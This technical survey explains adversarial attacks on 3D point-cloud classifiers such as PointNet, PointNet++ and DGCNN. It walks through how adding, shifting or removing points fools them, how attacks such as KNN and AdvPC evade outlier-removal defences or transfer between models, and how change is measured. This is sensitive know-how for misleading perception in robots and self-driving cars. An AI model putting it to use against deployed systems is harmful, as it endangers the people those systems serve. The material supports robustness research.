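# Adversarial attacks that add, shift or remove points in 3D point clouds, and why they are hard to defend against

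## Point clouds, the networks that classify them, and what an attacker may do

A point cloud is an unordered set of 3D coordinates sampled from the surface of an object or a scene. Laser scanners (lidar), depth cameras and stereo reconstruction all produce point clouds, and self-driving cars and robots use them to identify what is around them. Since 2016, this has usually been done with a neural network that takes the coordinates directly and outputs a label such as "chair" or "bottle". An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the network's input, usually one a person would barely notice, that makes the network output a wrong label.

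An attacker can add points to a point cloud, shift existing ones or remove some. Ji, Wang and colleagues argue in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* that this variety makes point clouds harder to defend than images, because most defences handle only one or two kinds of change and work poorly against attacks they weren't designed for. Nearly all the evidence comes from one narrow task, classifying single objects of about 1,024 points each.

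### A set instead of a grid

A computer stores a point cloud as a table with one row per point and three columns for x, y and z. Shuffling the rows doesn't change the shape, so a network has to give the same answer for all n! orderings of n points. In an image, by contrast, each pixel has a fixed place and fixed neighbours, which lets image networks slide the same small filter across the grid.

One early solution was to impose a grid. *3D ShapeNets* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2014) converted each shape into a block of 30 × 30 × 30 small cubes and marked each cube as inside or outside the object. A coarse block loses fine detail, but the computation needed for a finer one grows with the third power of the number of cubes along each side.

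Point clouds also have no fixed size, and their density is uneven. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi et al., 2017) lists perspective, distance from the sensor and motion among the causes of uneven sampling in real scans. The side of a chair facing the camera gets many points, and the far side may get none.

Point clouds give an attacker more freedom than images do. An image of a given size has a fixed number of pixels, so the attacker can only change their values. In a point cloud, as Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) point out in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, the attacker can also add a new point anywhere in space. (They attacked PointNet, a network Qi had designed.) This freedom also makes an attack harder to design, because the number of possible positions is enormous. It makes the attack harder to measure too. The size of an image attack is usually measured by comparing each pixel before and after,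 and this doesn't work when the original and altered clouds have different numbers of points.

### PointNet

In *PointNet*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) found a simple three-step way to handle unordered input, and most later networks build on it.

1. The network applies one shared function, h, to every point separately. This function is a stack of ordinary neural-network layers with 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024 units. It turns the three coordinates of a point into 1,024 numbers, the point's features.
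2. Max pooling follows. For each of the 1,024 features, the network keeps only the largest value that any point produces. A cloud of 1,024 points, which at this stage occupies a table of about a million numbers, shrinks to a single row of 1,024.
3. A classifier with two further layers (512 and 256 units) turns that row into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the label.

The scores are γ(max h(xᵢ)), where γ is the classifier and the maximum is taken over all points xᵢ, separately for each feature. The order of the points does not affect the maximum, and the same formula works for 500 points or 5,000.

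Suppose three points produce the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 for a feature. The pooled value is the maximum, 0.9. The points that produced 0.2 and 0.4 could move or disappear without changing it, as long as no new value exceeds 0.9. Points that supply at least one of the maxima are called critical points, and they matter a great deal to an attacker.

Qi and colleagues compared max pooling with the alternatives on ModelNet40, a standard set of 40 object classes. An ordinary network reached 24.2% accuracy on the raw table of points and 45.0% when the points were sorted first. The researchers argue that no sorting rule can stay stable when points move slightly. A recurrent network, which processes the points one after another, reached 78.5%. Averaging the features gave 83.8%, and taking their maximum gave 87.1%. The full PointNet adds two small sub-networks that each predict a matrix. One matrix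 brings the input into a standard pose, and the other does the same for the features after the first layers. Adding both raised accuracy to 89.2%.

### PointNet++ and DGCNN

PointNet's shared function processes each point separately, without using its neighbours. Before the pooling step, the network therefore can't distinguish a point on a flat tabletop from one on the rim of a cup. Two later networks add this local information. Together with PointNet, they are the most common victim models (the classifiers under attack).

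PointNet++ applies small PointNets to nested local groups. It first picks 512 centres by farthest point sampling, in which each new centre is the point farthest from the centres already chosen. Around each centre it collects the points within a radius of 0.2 (the whole object fits in a ball of radius 1), expresses their coordinates relative to the centre, and runs a small PointNet on the group. This gives 512 points, each with a summary of its surroundings. A second round reduces these to 128 groups of radius 0.4, and a last PointNet pools everything into a single row of 1,024 features for the classifier. A version for clouds of uneven density uses several radii at once, and its training deletes a random share of the points, up to 95%, from each example. Qi and colleagues report 90.7% accuracy on ModelNet40 for PointNet++ with 1,024 points.

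DGCNN, introduced by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018) in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds*, connects each point xᵢ to its 20 nearest neighbours instead of sorting points into groups. For every neighbour xⱼ, the network computes features from the position xᵢ, which locates the point on the object, and the difference xⱼ − xᵢ, which describes the local shape. It then takes the maximum of each feature over the neighbours, and these maxima become the new description of xᵢ.

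The network has four such layers and recomputes the neighbours before each one. From the second layer on, it finds neighbours by distance in feature space, so points on the two wings of an aeroplane can become neighbours although they are far apart in physical space. Recomputing the graph accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of the 92.9% accuracy that DGCNN reaches on ModelNet40. The neighbourhood size matters more, since accuracy falls to 90.5% with 5 neighbours and to 92.4% with 40. Wang and colleagues describe PointNet as a special case of their design, because removing all links between points reduces the layer to PointNet's.

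### The attack as a minimisation problem

The attacker has a cloud x that the victim model classifies correctly, and wants a cloud x' that is as close to x as possible and that the model gets wrong. It is hard to search directly for the closest cloud that satisfies the second condition. Xiang and colleagues therefore adopted a method from image attacks and combined both aims in one quantity, which the attacker then minimises:

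f(x') + λ·D(x, x')

The first term, f, measures how far the attack is from success. The network produces a raw score for each class before choosing a label. For an attacker who wants the label "chair", f is the highest score among the other classes minus the score for "chair", or zero if that difference is negative. If a bottle scores 8 for "bottle" and 5 for "chair", f is 3. Once "chair" leads, raising its score does not reduce f further.

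D measures how much the cloud has changed. When the attacker only shifts points, each new point has a known original, so D can be the Euclidean length of all the displacements taken together. When the attacker adds points, the added points have no originals, so D has to be a distance between sets, such as the Hausdorff or Chamfer distance.

Because the network is differentiable, the attacker can compute how f and D change when each coordinate moves slightly, move the coordinates a small step in the direction that lowers the sum, and repeat. A shifting attack moves the original points this way, while an adding attack moves only the new points.

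The weight λ sets how strongly the optimiser favours a small change over a successful attack. If λ is too small, the change to the cloud becomes obvious, and if it is too large, the cloud stays almost intact and the label never changes. No single value suits every object, so Xiang and colleagues chose λ by binary search in ten steps. At each step of such a search, the attacker runs the whole optimisation with a λ from the middle of the remaining interval, then halves the interval, moving to higher values if the attack succeeded (to demand a smaller change) and lower values if it failed. The attacker keeps the successful cloud with the smallest D.

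Gradient steps are less suited to removing points, because they move coordinates gradually and a point is either present or absent. Xiang and colleagues did not allow removal, so that the points would still cover the object's surface. Later attackers have estimated how much each point contributes to the correct label and deleted those that contribute most.

Ji and colleagues use the same sum but add a budget that keeps D below a fixed value and limits how many points the attacker may add or delete. Without a budget, an attacker can often reach a 100% success rate by moving points farther, so the distance needed is the more useful measure. Under a fixed budget, the success rate itself is informative.

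### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label, and an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. Targeted attacks are harder, so success rates for the two kinds are not comparable. Xiang and colleagues tested only targeted attacks against PointNet. They took 25 test objects from each of the ten largest ModelNet40 classes and tried to turn each object into each of the nine other classes, making 2,250 attempts in all. Ji and colleagues chose untargeted attacks for their benchmark, reasoning that a defence is tested most severely when the attacker's task is easiest.

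What the attacker knows about the victim model matters even more. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including the gradients that the minimisation needs. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the changed cloud on one model and tries it on another, which can succeed far less often. Xiang and colleagues took shifted clouds that had all fooled the original PointNet and tested them on other networks, counting any wrong label as a success. The clouds fooled PointNet++ 3.9% of the time and DGCNN 1.9% of the time. Even a second PointNet that differed only in its random starting weights was fooled just 5.5% of the time. Added clusters of points transferred better, fooling DGCNN 16.9% of the time and the second PointNet 48.3% of the time. These early attacks were not optimised for transfer, which later attacks target explicitly.

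Papers use the term "black-box" differently. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, Naderi and Bajić (2023) reserve it for attackers who see only the model's inputs and outputs, and call attackers with partial knowledge "grey-box". Ji and colleagues call their benchmark black-box, but assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and can train a copy of it. Under Naderi and Bajić's definition, that looks closer to grey-box. In practice, it is a transfer attack from a very similar model.

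In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of both the model and the defence. For example, if a system deletes isolated points before classification, the attacker can keep every altered point close to its neighbours. The attackers in the benchmark of Ji and colleagues do not know the defence, so its results do not show how well a defence would work against adaptive attacks.

### ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN

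ModelNet40 is part of a collection that Wu and colleagues assembled from online libraries of computer-designed 3D models. Crowd workers checked the category labels, and the team then removed stray items by hand, such as floors or a person standing next to the object. The 40-class set contains 12,311 shapes, 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Researchers usually sample 1,024 points, a number set by convention, evenly from the surface of each shape and scale them to fit in a ball of radius 1. The resulting clouds are complete, evenly covered and free of noise, which scans seldom are.

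In *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*, Uy, Pham and colleagues (2019) built ScanObjectNN to see how much such clean data had inflated the networks' accuracy. They extracted 2,902 objects in 15 classes from 700 scanned indoor scenes, with the holes, noise and missing sides that scanning produces. The simplest variant contains the objects alone. In the hardest, the box used to cut each object out of its scene is shifted by up to half its size, rotated and rescaled, so that parts of the object are missing and bits of wall or furniture are included. Because each object is cut out several times, this variant has 11,416 training and 2,882 test clouds, according to *Let Images Give You More* (2022).

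The table gives the share of objects classified correctly without an attack. Wang and colleagues list the ModelNet40 figures, and the others come from Uy and colleagues.

| Network | ModelNet40 | ScanObjectNN, objects alone | ScanObjectNN, hardest variant | Trained on ModelNet40, tested on ScanObjectNN objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointNet | 89.2% | 79.2% | 68.2% | 42.3% |
| PointNet++ | 90.7% | 84.3% | 77.9% | 43.6% |
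| DGCNN | 92.9% | 86.2% | 78.1% | 49.3% |

The last column covers only the 11 classes that the two sets share, but every network trained on clean shapes still recognised fewer than half of the real objects. The smaller drop in the second column may partly reflect less training data, since ScanObjectNN has about a quarter as many original objects as ModelNet40. Accuracy under attack, the share of attacked inputs that a model still classifies correctly, means little without the accuracy on unattacked inputs. For PointNet, 65% under attack would be a loss of 24 percentage points on ModelNet40 but only 3 on the hardest variant of ScanObjectNN.

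## What adding, shifting and removing points do to the network's features

PointNet's classifier receives only the 1,024 pooled maxima, so an attack on PointNet has to change at least one of them. The effect of adding, shifting or removing points depends on which points supply the maxima and which positions in space would produce higher values.

### Critical points and the upper-bound set

In the PointNet paper, Qi and colleagues proved that some changes to a cloud have no effect at all on the output. Every cloud S has a critical set C, made up of its critical points, and a larger upper-bound set N. Any cloud T that contains all of C and stays inside N gets exactly the same scores as S:

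f(T) = f(S) whenever C ⊆ T ⊆ N

To prove this, we pick one point that supplies the maximum for each feature. These points form C. There are at most 1,024 of them, one per feature, and usually fewer because one point can supply several maxima. While all of C is present, no maximum can fall. N contains every position in space whose features are all less than or equal to the pooled values, so points from N can't raise a maximum. The maxima therefore stay the same, and the classifier receives the same row of numbers.

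To find N, Qi and colleagues ran points from all over a cube of side 2 through the network and kept those whose features did not exceed any of the pooled values. The critical points they plotted roughly traced the object's skeleton.

Under the limit of 1,024 critical points, every point in a cloud of 1,024 could be critical, but the measured number is lower. *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting* (2019) reports about 450 to 500 critical points for PointNet on ModelNet clouds of 2,048 points, roughly a quarter of each cloud. These points supply all 1,024 features, so each accounts for slightly more than two on average.

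The proof assumes that a point's features depend on that point alone. This doesn't fully hold for the full PointNet, because its two alignment sub-networks each use max pooling to compute a matrix from the whole cloud. A point that supplies no maximum in the main network can still alter one of these matrices and so change every point's features. The result still holds if C includes the critical points of both sub-networks and N keeps only the positions that don't change the maxima in any of the three pooling steps. C can then have up to 3,072 points. Qi and colleagues ran their main robustness tests on the simpler network without alignment.

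### Random loss and chosen changes

In those tests, removing half of the points lowered PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 by 3.8 percentage points when the original points were a random sample of the surface, and by 2.4 percentage points when farthest point sampling had spread them evenly. The accuracy of VoxNet, a network that works on a grid of small cubes, fell from 86.3% to 46.0% when it lost half of its input points.

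The critical-subset result can't explain this on its own. Removing half of a cloud at random also removes about half of its critical points, so the condition C ⊆ T no longer holds and some maxima fall, though usually not far. *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting* explains the slow decline by the fact that when a critical point is removed, the point with the next-highest value becomes critical. Because h is continuous, nearby points have similar features, and on a well-sampled surface a removed point nearly always has a close neighbour that remains.

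An attacker can remove that neighbour too. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, removed the points that supplied the most maxima, recomputed the critical points, and repeated. Removing 200 of 1,024 points this way lowered PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 58.1%, compared with 87.7% when the 200 points were chosen at random. Accuracy fell to 44.3% when they chose points by their proposed saliency scores instead. Qi and colleagues had attributed PointNet's robustness to critical points, but *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) reports successful attacks based on those points.

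Gradient-based attacks mainly move critical points, even when they aren't designed to target them. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020) notes that max pooling passes the gradient for each feature back to a single point. All other points have a gradient of zero, so the attack can't move them until they become critical. *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (2019) describes these points as hidden from the attacker and counts this as a source of robustness. This robustness is limited because the attack can still move every point on which the output currently depends. In the shifting attack of Xiang and colleagues, on point clouds that fit inside a ball of radius 1, about 80% of the points moved by less than 0.005, and the attack still succeeded every time.

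*Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) compares the points an attack altered with PointNet's critical points. About 50% of the altered points were critical, and 80% were either critical or among the five nearest neighbours of a critical point. The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a quarter of all points are critical and evenly scattered, about 80% of randomly picked points would also qualify. The 50% figure is about twice what chance would give under the same assumptions.

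Adding random points does more harm than removing points at random. PointNet kept more than 80% accuracy when 20% of the points were outliers scattered through the ball, but only if it had been trained with such outliers. An added point is harmless if it lies in N, but otherwise it raises at least one of the 1,024 pooled features.

Adding a single point can greatly reduce a network's accuracy, even if the point's position isn't optimised. In *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks for Sets*, Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025) added one point to each ModelNet40 test cloud, using the point farthest from the origin in the whole collection. A small network with max pooling lost 20.1 percentage points of accuracy, while one that averaged the features lost 2.0. In a cloud of 1,024 points, a new point shifts the average of a feature by less than a thousandth of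 the difference between its own value and the old average, but it can raise the maximum all the way to its own value. Averaging did worse when every element changed a little. In a test on film reviews, which the networks read as sets of word vectors, adding random noise to every vector lowered accuracy by 13.6 percentage points with averaging and 4.8 with max pooling.

### Adding raises, removing lowers

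A toy network that computes two features for each of three points shows the effect of each kind of change. Point A has features (3, 0), B has (1, 4) and C has (2, 1).

| Change | Features after the change | Pooled features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | A (3, 0), B (1, 4), C (2, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Remove C | A (3, 0), B (1, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Remove A | B (1, 4), C (2, 1) | (2, 4) |
| Add D | A (3, 0), B (1, 4), C (2, 1), D (5, 0) | (5, 4) |
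| Shift B | A (3, 0), B (1, 2), C (2, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Shift B elsewhere | A (3, 0), B (4, 1), C (2, 1) | (4, 1) |

A and B are the critical points. C doesn't supply the maximum for either feature, so removing it changes nothing. Any position whose first feature is at most 3 and whose second is at most 4 belongs to the upper-bound set.

The pattern holds for any number of points and features. The maximum over a set is never smaller than the maximum over a part of that set, so under max pooling, adding points can only raise a pooled feature and removing points can only lower one. Shifting a point is equivalent to removing it and adding it back at a new position, so it can raise some features and lower others. In the last row of the table, the first feature rises and the second falls.

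Adding and removing also differ in how much one point can change a feature. Removing A lowers the first feature only to 2, because C has the next-highest value. To lower it further, the attacker has to remove C as well. In general, removing k points can't lower a feature below its (k+1)th-highest value, and on a densely sampled surface many points may have values close to the highest. By contrast, one added point can raise a feature to the highest value that h reaches anywhere the attacker may place the point, and the same point can raise other features too.

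The classifier γ can treat a high feature value as evidence for one class and against another, so adding points doesn't necessarily strengthen the correct label, and removing them doesn't necessarily weaken it. An attacker who wants a bottle classified as a vase can add points to raise features that support "vase" or count against "bottle", but can't lower the features that support "bottle" this way. Removing points can lower features that support "bottle" or count against "vase", but can't raise any. Because the two attacks can produce the same wrong label through different features, a defence that blocks one won't necessarily block the other.

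### Why the rule fails for PointNet++ and DGCNN

The argument so far holds only if each point keeps its features when other points are added or removed. In PointNet++ and DGCNN, a point's features depend on its neighbours, so adding or removing nearby points changes them. Zheng and colleagues therefore restrict the critical-subset result to networks built like PointNet, the only ones on which they could use their critical-point attack.

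In PointNet++, a change can begin to spread at the sampling step. Farthest point sampling is likely to pick a stray point away from the object as one of the 512 centres, and this can change which other points it picks. Removing a centre has a similar effect. Shifting a centre slightly changes the relative coordinates of every point in its group, including points that stayed where they were. Groups also have a maximum size, as Qi and colleagues mention, so a new point in a full group can displace an old one. The network still ends in max pooling, but changing one point can now affect the features computed from others before they are pooled.

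With DGCNN's design, adding a point can lower a pooled feature. Suppose two points lie on a line at positions 0 and 3, each is linked to its single nearest neighbour, and the only feature is the neighbour's position minus the point's own. The values are 3 and −3, and the pooled feature is their maximum, 3. A point added at position 1 becomes the nearest neighbour of both original points, whose values change to 1 and −2. Its own value is −1, so the maximum drops to 1. Removing the new point raises the maximum back to 3.

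The real DGCNN uses 20 neighbours instead of one, but a new point can displace the twentieth in the same way. The network rebuilds its neighbour lists at each later layer, so a change to only a few points in the first layer can alter the lists of other points in the second, including some on distant parts of the object.

Both networks can still cope with random loss of points. Qi and colleagues found that the version of PointNet++ with several radii lost less than 1 percentage point of accuracy when the cloud shrank from 1,024 to 256 points. However, it had been trained with points randomly removed, and a single-radius version trained without this failed on sparse clouds. Wang and colleagues found that DGCNN still gave reasonable results with half of the points missing, but that its accuracy fell steeply below 512 points. These are measurements of average behaviour, and neither network has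 a counterpart to PointNet's critical set that would guarantee an unchanged output.

### Measuring the size of a change

For shifting, the usual measure of how much a cloud has changed is an Lₚ norm, which combines the displacements of all points. If sᵢ is an original point and s'ᵢ the same point after the attack, then

Lₚ = (Σᵢ |sᵢ − s'ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The Euclidean length is the case p = 2. As p grows, the largest displacement dominates. When the number of points changes, some points have no counterpart, so the sum is undefined.

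Even when an attack only shifts points, the L₂ distance doesn't determine how the change is distributed among them. Xiang and colleagues needed an average L₂ distance of 0.30 for their targeted attacks on PointNet. A shift of that size could move all 1,024 points equally, by less than 0.01 each, or move a single point by almost a third of the ball's radius.

The Hausdorff and Chamfer distances do without partners. For each point y of the attacked cloud S', both look up the nearest point x of the original cloud S and square the distance. The Hausdorff distance keeps the largest result and the Chamfer distance takes the average:

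D_H(S, S') = max over y in S' of [min over x in S of ‖x − y‖²]

D_C(S, S') = (1/|S'|) · Σ over y in S' of [min over x in S of ‖x − y‖²]

Here |S'| is the number of points in the attacked cloud. Xiang and colleagues used these one-sided forms for adding attacks. They left out the reverse distance, from each original point to the nearest point of the attacked cloud, because their attack kept all the original points and so this distance would have been zero.

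When an attacker only removes points, both one-sided distances are zero. Every remaining point is an original point, so its distance to the nearest original point is zero, which makes the maximum and the average zero too. Both measures would stay at zero even if the attacker removed 1,023 of 1,024 points.

Shifting can exploit the same gap. If the attacker moves A onto B's exact position in the toy example, every point of the new cloud still coincides with an original point, so both distances are zero. A now has B's features, (1, 4), and the pool becomes (2, 4), just as if the attacker had removed A.

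A two-sided Hausdorff distance, the larger of the two one-sided values, detects some removals that the one-sided distance misses. If a chair loses a leg, the original points of that leg are far from everything that remains, so the distance is large. Nikolentzos and Skianis also prove that, if two sets of feature vectors are an unsquared two-sided Hausdorff distance δ apart, their pooled features differ by at most √d·δ, where d is the number of features. For PointNet's 1,024 features, √d is 32. No such bound holds for the one-sided distance, since removing A changes the pooled features while the distance stays at zero. But the two-sided distance also stays small if an attacker removes every second point from a dense surface, because each missing point still has a close neighbour.

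The Hausdorff and Chamfer distances favor different ways of adding points. The Hausdorff distance depends only on the farthest point, so adding 500 points at a distance of 0.1 gives the same value as adding one. The Chamfer distance averages squared distances over all points, so a single outlier barely changes it. Adding one point at a distance of 0.5 from a cloud of 1,024 points gives a Chamfer distance of about 0.00024. Shifting all 1,024 points by about 0.016 gives the same value, as long as each stays closest to its own original position.

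When Xiang and colleagues minimised the Hausdorff distance, their attack added 88 points on average, and none was farther than 0.18 from the object. When they minimised the Chamfer distance, it added only 51 points, but the farthest was 0.42 away. They had to count the added points separately, because a count changes in whole steps and so has no gradient the optimiser can use.

Another candidate is the earth mover's distance, which treats each cloud as one unit of mass spread equally over its points and measures the least work needed to turn one cloud into the other. It is defined for clouds of different sizes and can measure the effect of adding, shifting or removing points. A bound in Nikolentzos and Skianis's paper implies that adding one point anywhere in the ball to a cloud of 1,024 points produces a distance of at most about 0.002. Shifting every point by 0.002 can produce the same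 distance, but the two changes may have very different effects on the output of max pooling.

| Measure | Shifting | Adding | Removing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lₚ norm | Combined displacement | Undefined | Undefined |
| One-sided Hausdorff | Largest squared distance to an original point | Same, however many points are added | Always 0 |
| One-sided Chamfer | Average squared distance to an original point | Same, with single outliers diluted | Always 0 |
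| Change in the number of points | Always 0 | Points added | Points removed |

No single budget in the table covers all three kinds of attack. Shifting needs a limit on distance, and removing needs a limit on the number of points removed. Adding needs both kinds of limit, because a count alone allows a point anywhere in space and a limit on Hausdorff distance alone allows any number of points near the surface. Success rates under these budgets can't be compared directly, because there is no agreed way to decide whether shifting every point by 0.01 is a smaller change than removing 100 points.

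## Attacks that shift points

Researchers have studied shifting points more than adding or removing them. Shifting leaves the number of points unchanged, so an attacker can treat a cloud of 1,024 points as a list of 3,072 coordinates and, with few changes, use methods developed for attacking images. These methods fool PointNet easily, but they leave stray points around the object, and a cloud altered to fool one network rarely fools another. Most later shifting attacks try to fix one of these two problems.

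### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. The attacker computes the loss J, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and finds how J changes with each coordinate. Every coordinate then moves by the same amount ε in the direction that increases J:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

If the gradient at one point is (0.5, −0.01, 0.2) and ε is 0.05, the point moves by (0.05, −0.05, 0.05). The second coordinate moves as far as the first, although its effect on the loss is 50 times smaller. If none of the gradient's three components is zero, the point can only move in one of eight diagonal directions.

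*Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* tests two versions without this restriction. One scales the whole cloud's gradient to a fixed length, so a point with a gradient ten times as large as another's moves ten times as far. The other scales each point's gradient separately, so every point with a nonzero gradient moves the same distance in its own direction.

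A single step relies on the gradient at the starting position, which soon becomes outdated. In PointNet, for example, the first gradient doesn't reflect points that only become critical after the step. The iterated version, usually called IFGM, takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. With whole-cloud scaling, taking ten steps instead of one raised the untargeted success rate on ModelNet40 from 58.8% to 90.1% against PointNet and from 36.5% to 96.4% against PointNet++. On a subset of 16 clearly distinct classes, the ten-step attack on PointNet also moved the points less, with an average L₂ distance of 0.6 compared with 1.0 for the single step.

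Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a correction after each step. If the step takes the cloud outside the budget, the attacker replaces it with the nearest cloud within the budget. When each coordinate can change by at most 0.05, the attacker clips any coordinate that has moved too far, so one that started at 0.30 and has reached 0.37 goes back to 0.35. When the budget limits the L₂ length of the whole shift, the attacker shrinks all displacements by the same factor.

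PGD keeps moving points after the label changes, because the loss can usually rise further. Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, tuned PGD and IFGM for the highest success rate on PointNet, and both reached 100%. On average, PGD moved 1,003 of the 1,024 points, with an L₂ distance of 2.80, and IFGM moved 670, with a distance of 1.20.

### The smallest shift that works

PGD searches for the highest loss within a budget, whereas the shifting attack of Xiang and colleagues, which later papers call 3D-Adv, searches for the smallest shift that produces the target label. It succeeded on every attempt against PointNet, with an average L₂ distance of 0.30, ranging from 0.09 for the easiest pair of classes to 0.47 for the hardest.

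Once the network scores the target class highest, the misclassification term f can't fall any further, so the optimiser only makes the shift smaller. The finished cloud therefore lies just past the boundary between two classes. That boundary lies elsewhere in other networks, which probably explains why these clouds rarely fooled them.

### Why points leave the surface

An object's surface is two-dimensional, so each point can move along it in two directions and off it in the third. Neither the loss nor the L₂ distance measures whether a point stays on the surface. Sliding a point 0.1 along a tabletop adds the same L₂ distance as lifting it by 0.1, although the slide is almost invisible and the lift leaves the point in mid-air.

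With max pooling, an attacker often gains more by moving points off the object's surface than along it. A point that moves a short way along a well-sampled surface ends up near points with similar features, so it can't raise a maximum by much. A point off the surface can produce a feature value that no point on the object produces. Under whole-cloud scaling, the few critical points with the largest gradients account for most of the movement.

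*Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* measures how much the iterated attack depends on this freedom. ModelNet40 objects are triangle meshes, so each point has a triangle from which it was sampled. The modified attack projects each shifted point p' back onto the plane of its triangle:

p_proj = p' − n·(n · (p' − t))

Here n is the unit vector perpendicular to the triangle and t is one of its corners. If the projected point falls outside the triangle, the attack moves it to the edge. This projection cut the attack's success rate from 90.1% to 26.0% against PointNet and from 96.4% to 24.5% against PointNet++. Larger steps raised the success rate only to between 30% and 40%. Capping each point's shift at the average spacing between neighbouring points weakened the attack much less, and it still succeeded 77.0% of the time against PointNet.

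Most of the successes thus depended on moving points off the surface. The 26.0% that remained succeeded even though every point still lay exactly on the original object and only the spread of the points over the surface had changed.

Liu, Yu and Su (2019) made the strict projection adjustable in *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds*. Their attack maximises J while keeping every point within a distance τ of the surface. After each gradient step, it moves any point beyond this limit back to distance τ. Setting τ = 0 gives the strict version. Points can slide freely along the surface because the limit applies to distance from the surface, not from the points' original positions. The attack estimates the surface by building a triangle mesh from the point cloud, so the attacker doesn't need the original 3D model.

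### Penalties and constraints that hide the shift

Other attacks also use gradient steps or optimisation, but they penalise different things or allow different movements. Five of them, KNN, GeoA3, SI, AOF and HiT, are now standard baselines.

**KNN** penalises isolated points. For each point of the attacked cloud, the attacker computes the average squared distance to its k nearest neighbours:

dᵢ = (1/k) · Σ over the k neighbours of ‖x'ᵢ − x'ⱼ‖²

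A stray point has a large dᵢ, so the attack adds a penalty on large values to the sum, which pulls the point back. A group of points can still leave the surface together if they stay close to each other. The attack also rebuilds a mesh from the shifted points and resamples it, which smooths the result.

Statistical outlier removal (SOR), a defence that deletes isolated points, uses nearly the same quantity as the penalty, so a lower penalty should help the attack survive this defence. Tang, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* that KNN still fooled PointNet 32.0% of the time after SOR, compared with 13.3% for 3D-Adv.

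**GeoA3** preserves local curvature. One way to measure curvature at a point is to draw lines to its neighbours and see how far they tilt out of the surface:

κᵢ = (1/k) · Σ over the k neighbours of |nᵢ · (xⱼ − xᵢ)/‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖|

Here nᵢ is the unit normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface at that point. On a flat tabletop, every line from a point to its neighbours lies in the surface, so κ is 0. If the attacker lifts a point by 0.05 and its neighbours are 0.05 away horizontally, the lines to them run at 45 degrees and κ rises to about 0.71. The penalty compares the curvature at each shifted point with the curvature at the nearest original point. It is therefore large for a point lifted off a tabletop but may be small for the same point in the folds of a plant.

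**SI**, short for shape-invariant, restricts the direction of movement. From each proposed shift δ it removes the part that points along the normal:

δ_tangent = δ − n·(n · δ)

The point then moves only in the tangent plane, the plane that touches the surface at that point. This is the same as projecting onto a mesh triangle, except that the point can move past the triangle's edge. The projected attack fooled PointNet 26.0% of the time, while SI reached 99.3% in the tests of Tang and colleagues.

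Part of that gain may come from points that leave the object. A tangent plane follows a curved surface only over a short distance, and a point near the rim of a table can slide past it. In the comparison in *Less Is More*, SI had a smaller Chamfer distance than GeoA3 on PointNet, meaning its points were closer to the original cloud on average, but its Hausdorff distance, which measures the farthest point, was more than four times as large.

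**AOF** links neighbouring points into a graph and uses it to split the coordinates into frequency components. Low-frequency components change slowly from neighbour to neighbour and describe the overall shape, while high-frequency components hold fine detail and noise. A single stray point is almost entirely high-frequency. AOF concentrates its changes in the low frequencies, which produces a broad, smooth distortion that doesn't depend on any one point. However, the overall change is larger. On PointNet, Tang and colleagues measured a Chamfer distance for AOF more than six times that for SI.

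**HiT** hides the change in complicated parts of the object, where people are less likely to notice it. The attacker looks for places where the network is sensitive and the geometry is already irregular. A shift at one of these centres then spreads to nearby points with a weight that falls with distance r:

w(r) = exp(−r²/2σ²)

A point at distance σ from the centre moves about 61% as far as the centre, and a point at 3σ moves about 1% as far, which creates a smooth local bump or dent. Despite this smoothness, the attack transferred poorly in tests by Tang and colleagues. HiT clouds computed on PointNet fooled DGCNN 11.1% of the time, less often than any of the other nine attacks.

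### AdvPC and transfer

AdvPC was designed for transfer. Its extra component is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a cloud into a short code and rebuilds the cloud from it. The code has little room for unusual detail, so rebuilding tends to remove small irregular shifts. The attacker uses this as a filter. In its simplest form, the sum to minimise becomes

f(x') + γ·f(G(x'))

where G(x') is the rebuilt cloud and γ sets the weight of the second term. The victim model has to misclassify both the shifted cloud and its rebuilt version. A shift that exploits a peculiarity of one network will probably disappear in the rebuilding. A shift that survives has become part of the shape as the autoencoder represents it, and is more likely to affect other networks too.

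Tang, Gao and colleagues tested this in *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025), using ShapeNet Part, a set of clean computer-designed objects in 16 classes. They computed the attacks on PointNet and let each coordinate change by at most 0.18. AdvPC then fooled PointNet++ 15.0% of the time and DGCNN 11.9%, compared with 1.0% and 1.3% for 3D-Adv. AOF did better than both, with 25.2% and 17.0%, although it doesn't use an autoencoder. When they computed the attacks on DGCNN instead, AdvPC did slightly better than AOF against PointNet++.

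AdvPC and 3D-Adv had the same budget, but the comparison is not entirely equal. 3D-Adv keeps shortening its shift after it succeeds, so it leaves most of the budget unused. When the budget grew from 0.18 to 0.45, 3D-Adv's success rate against PointNet++ stayed near 1%, while AdvPC's rose to 18.7%.

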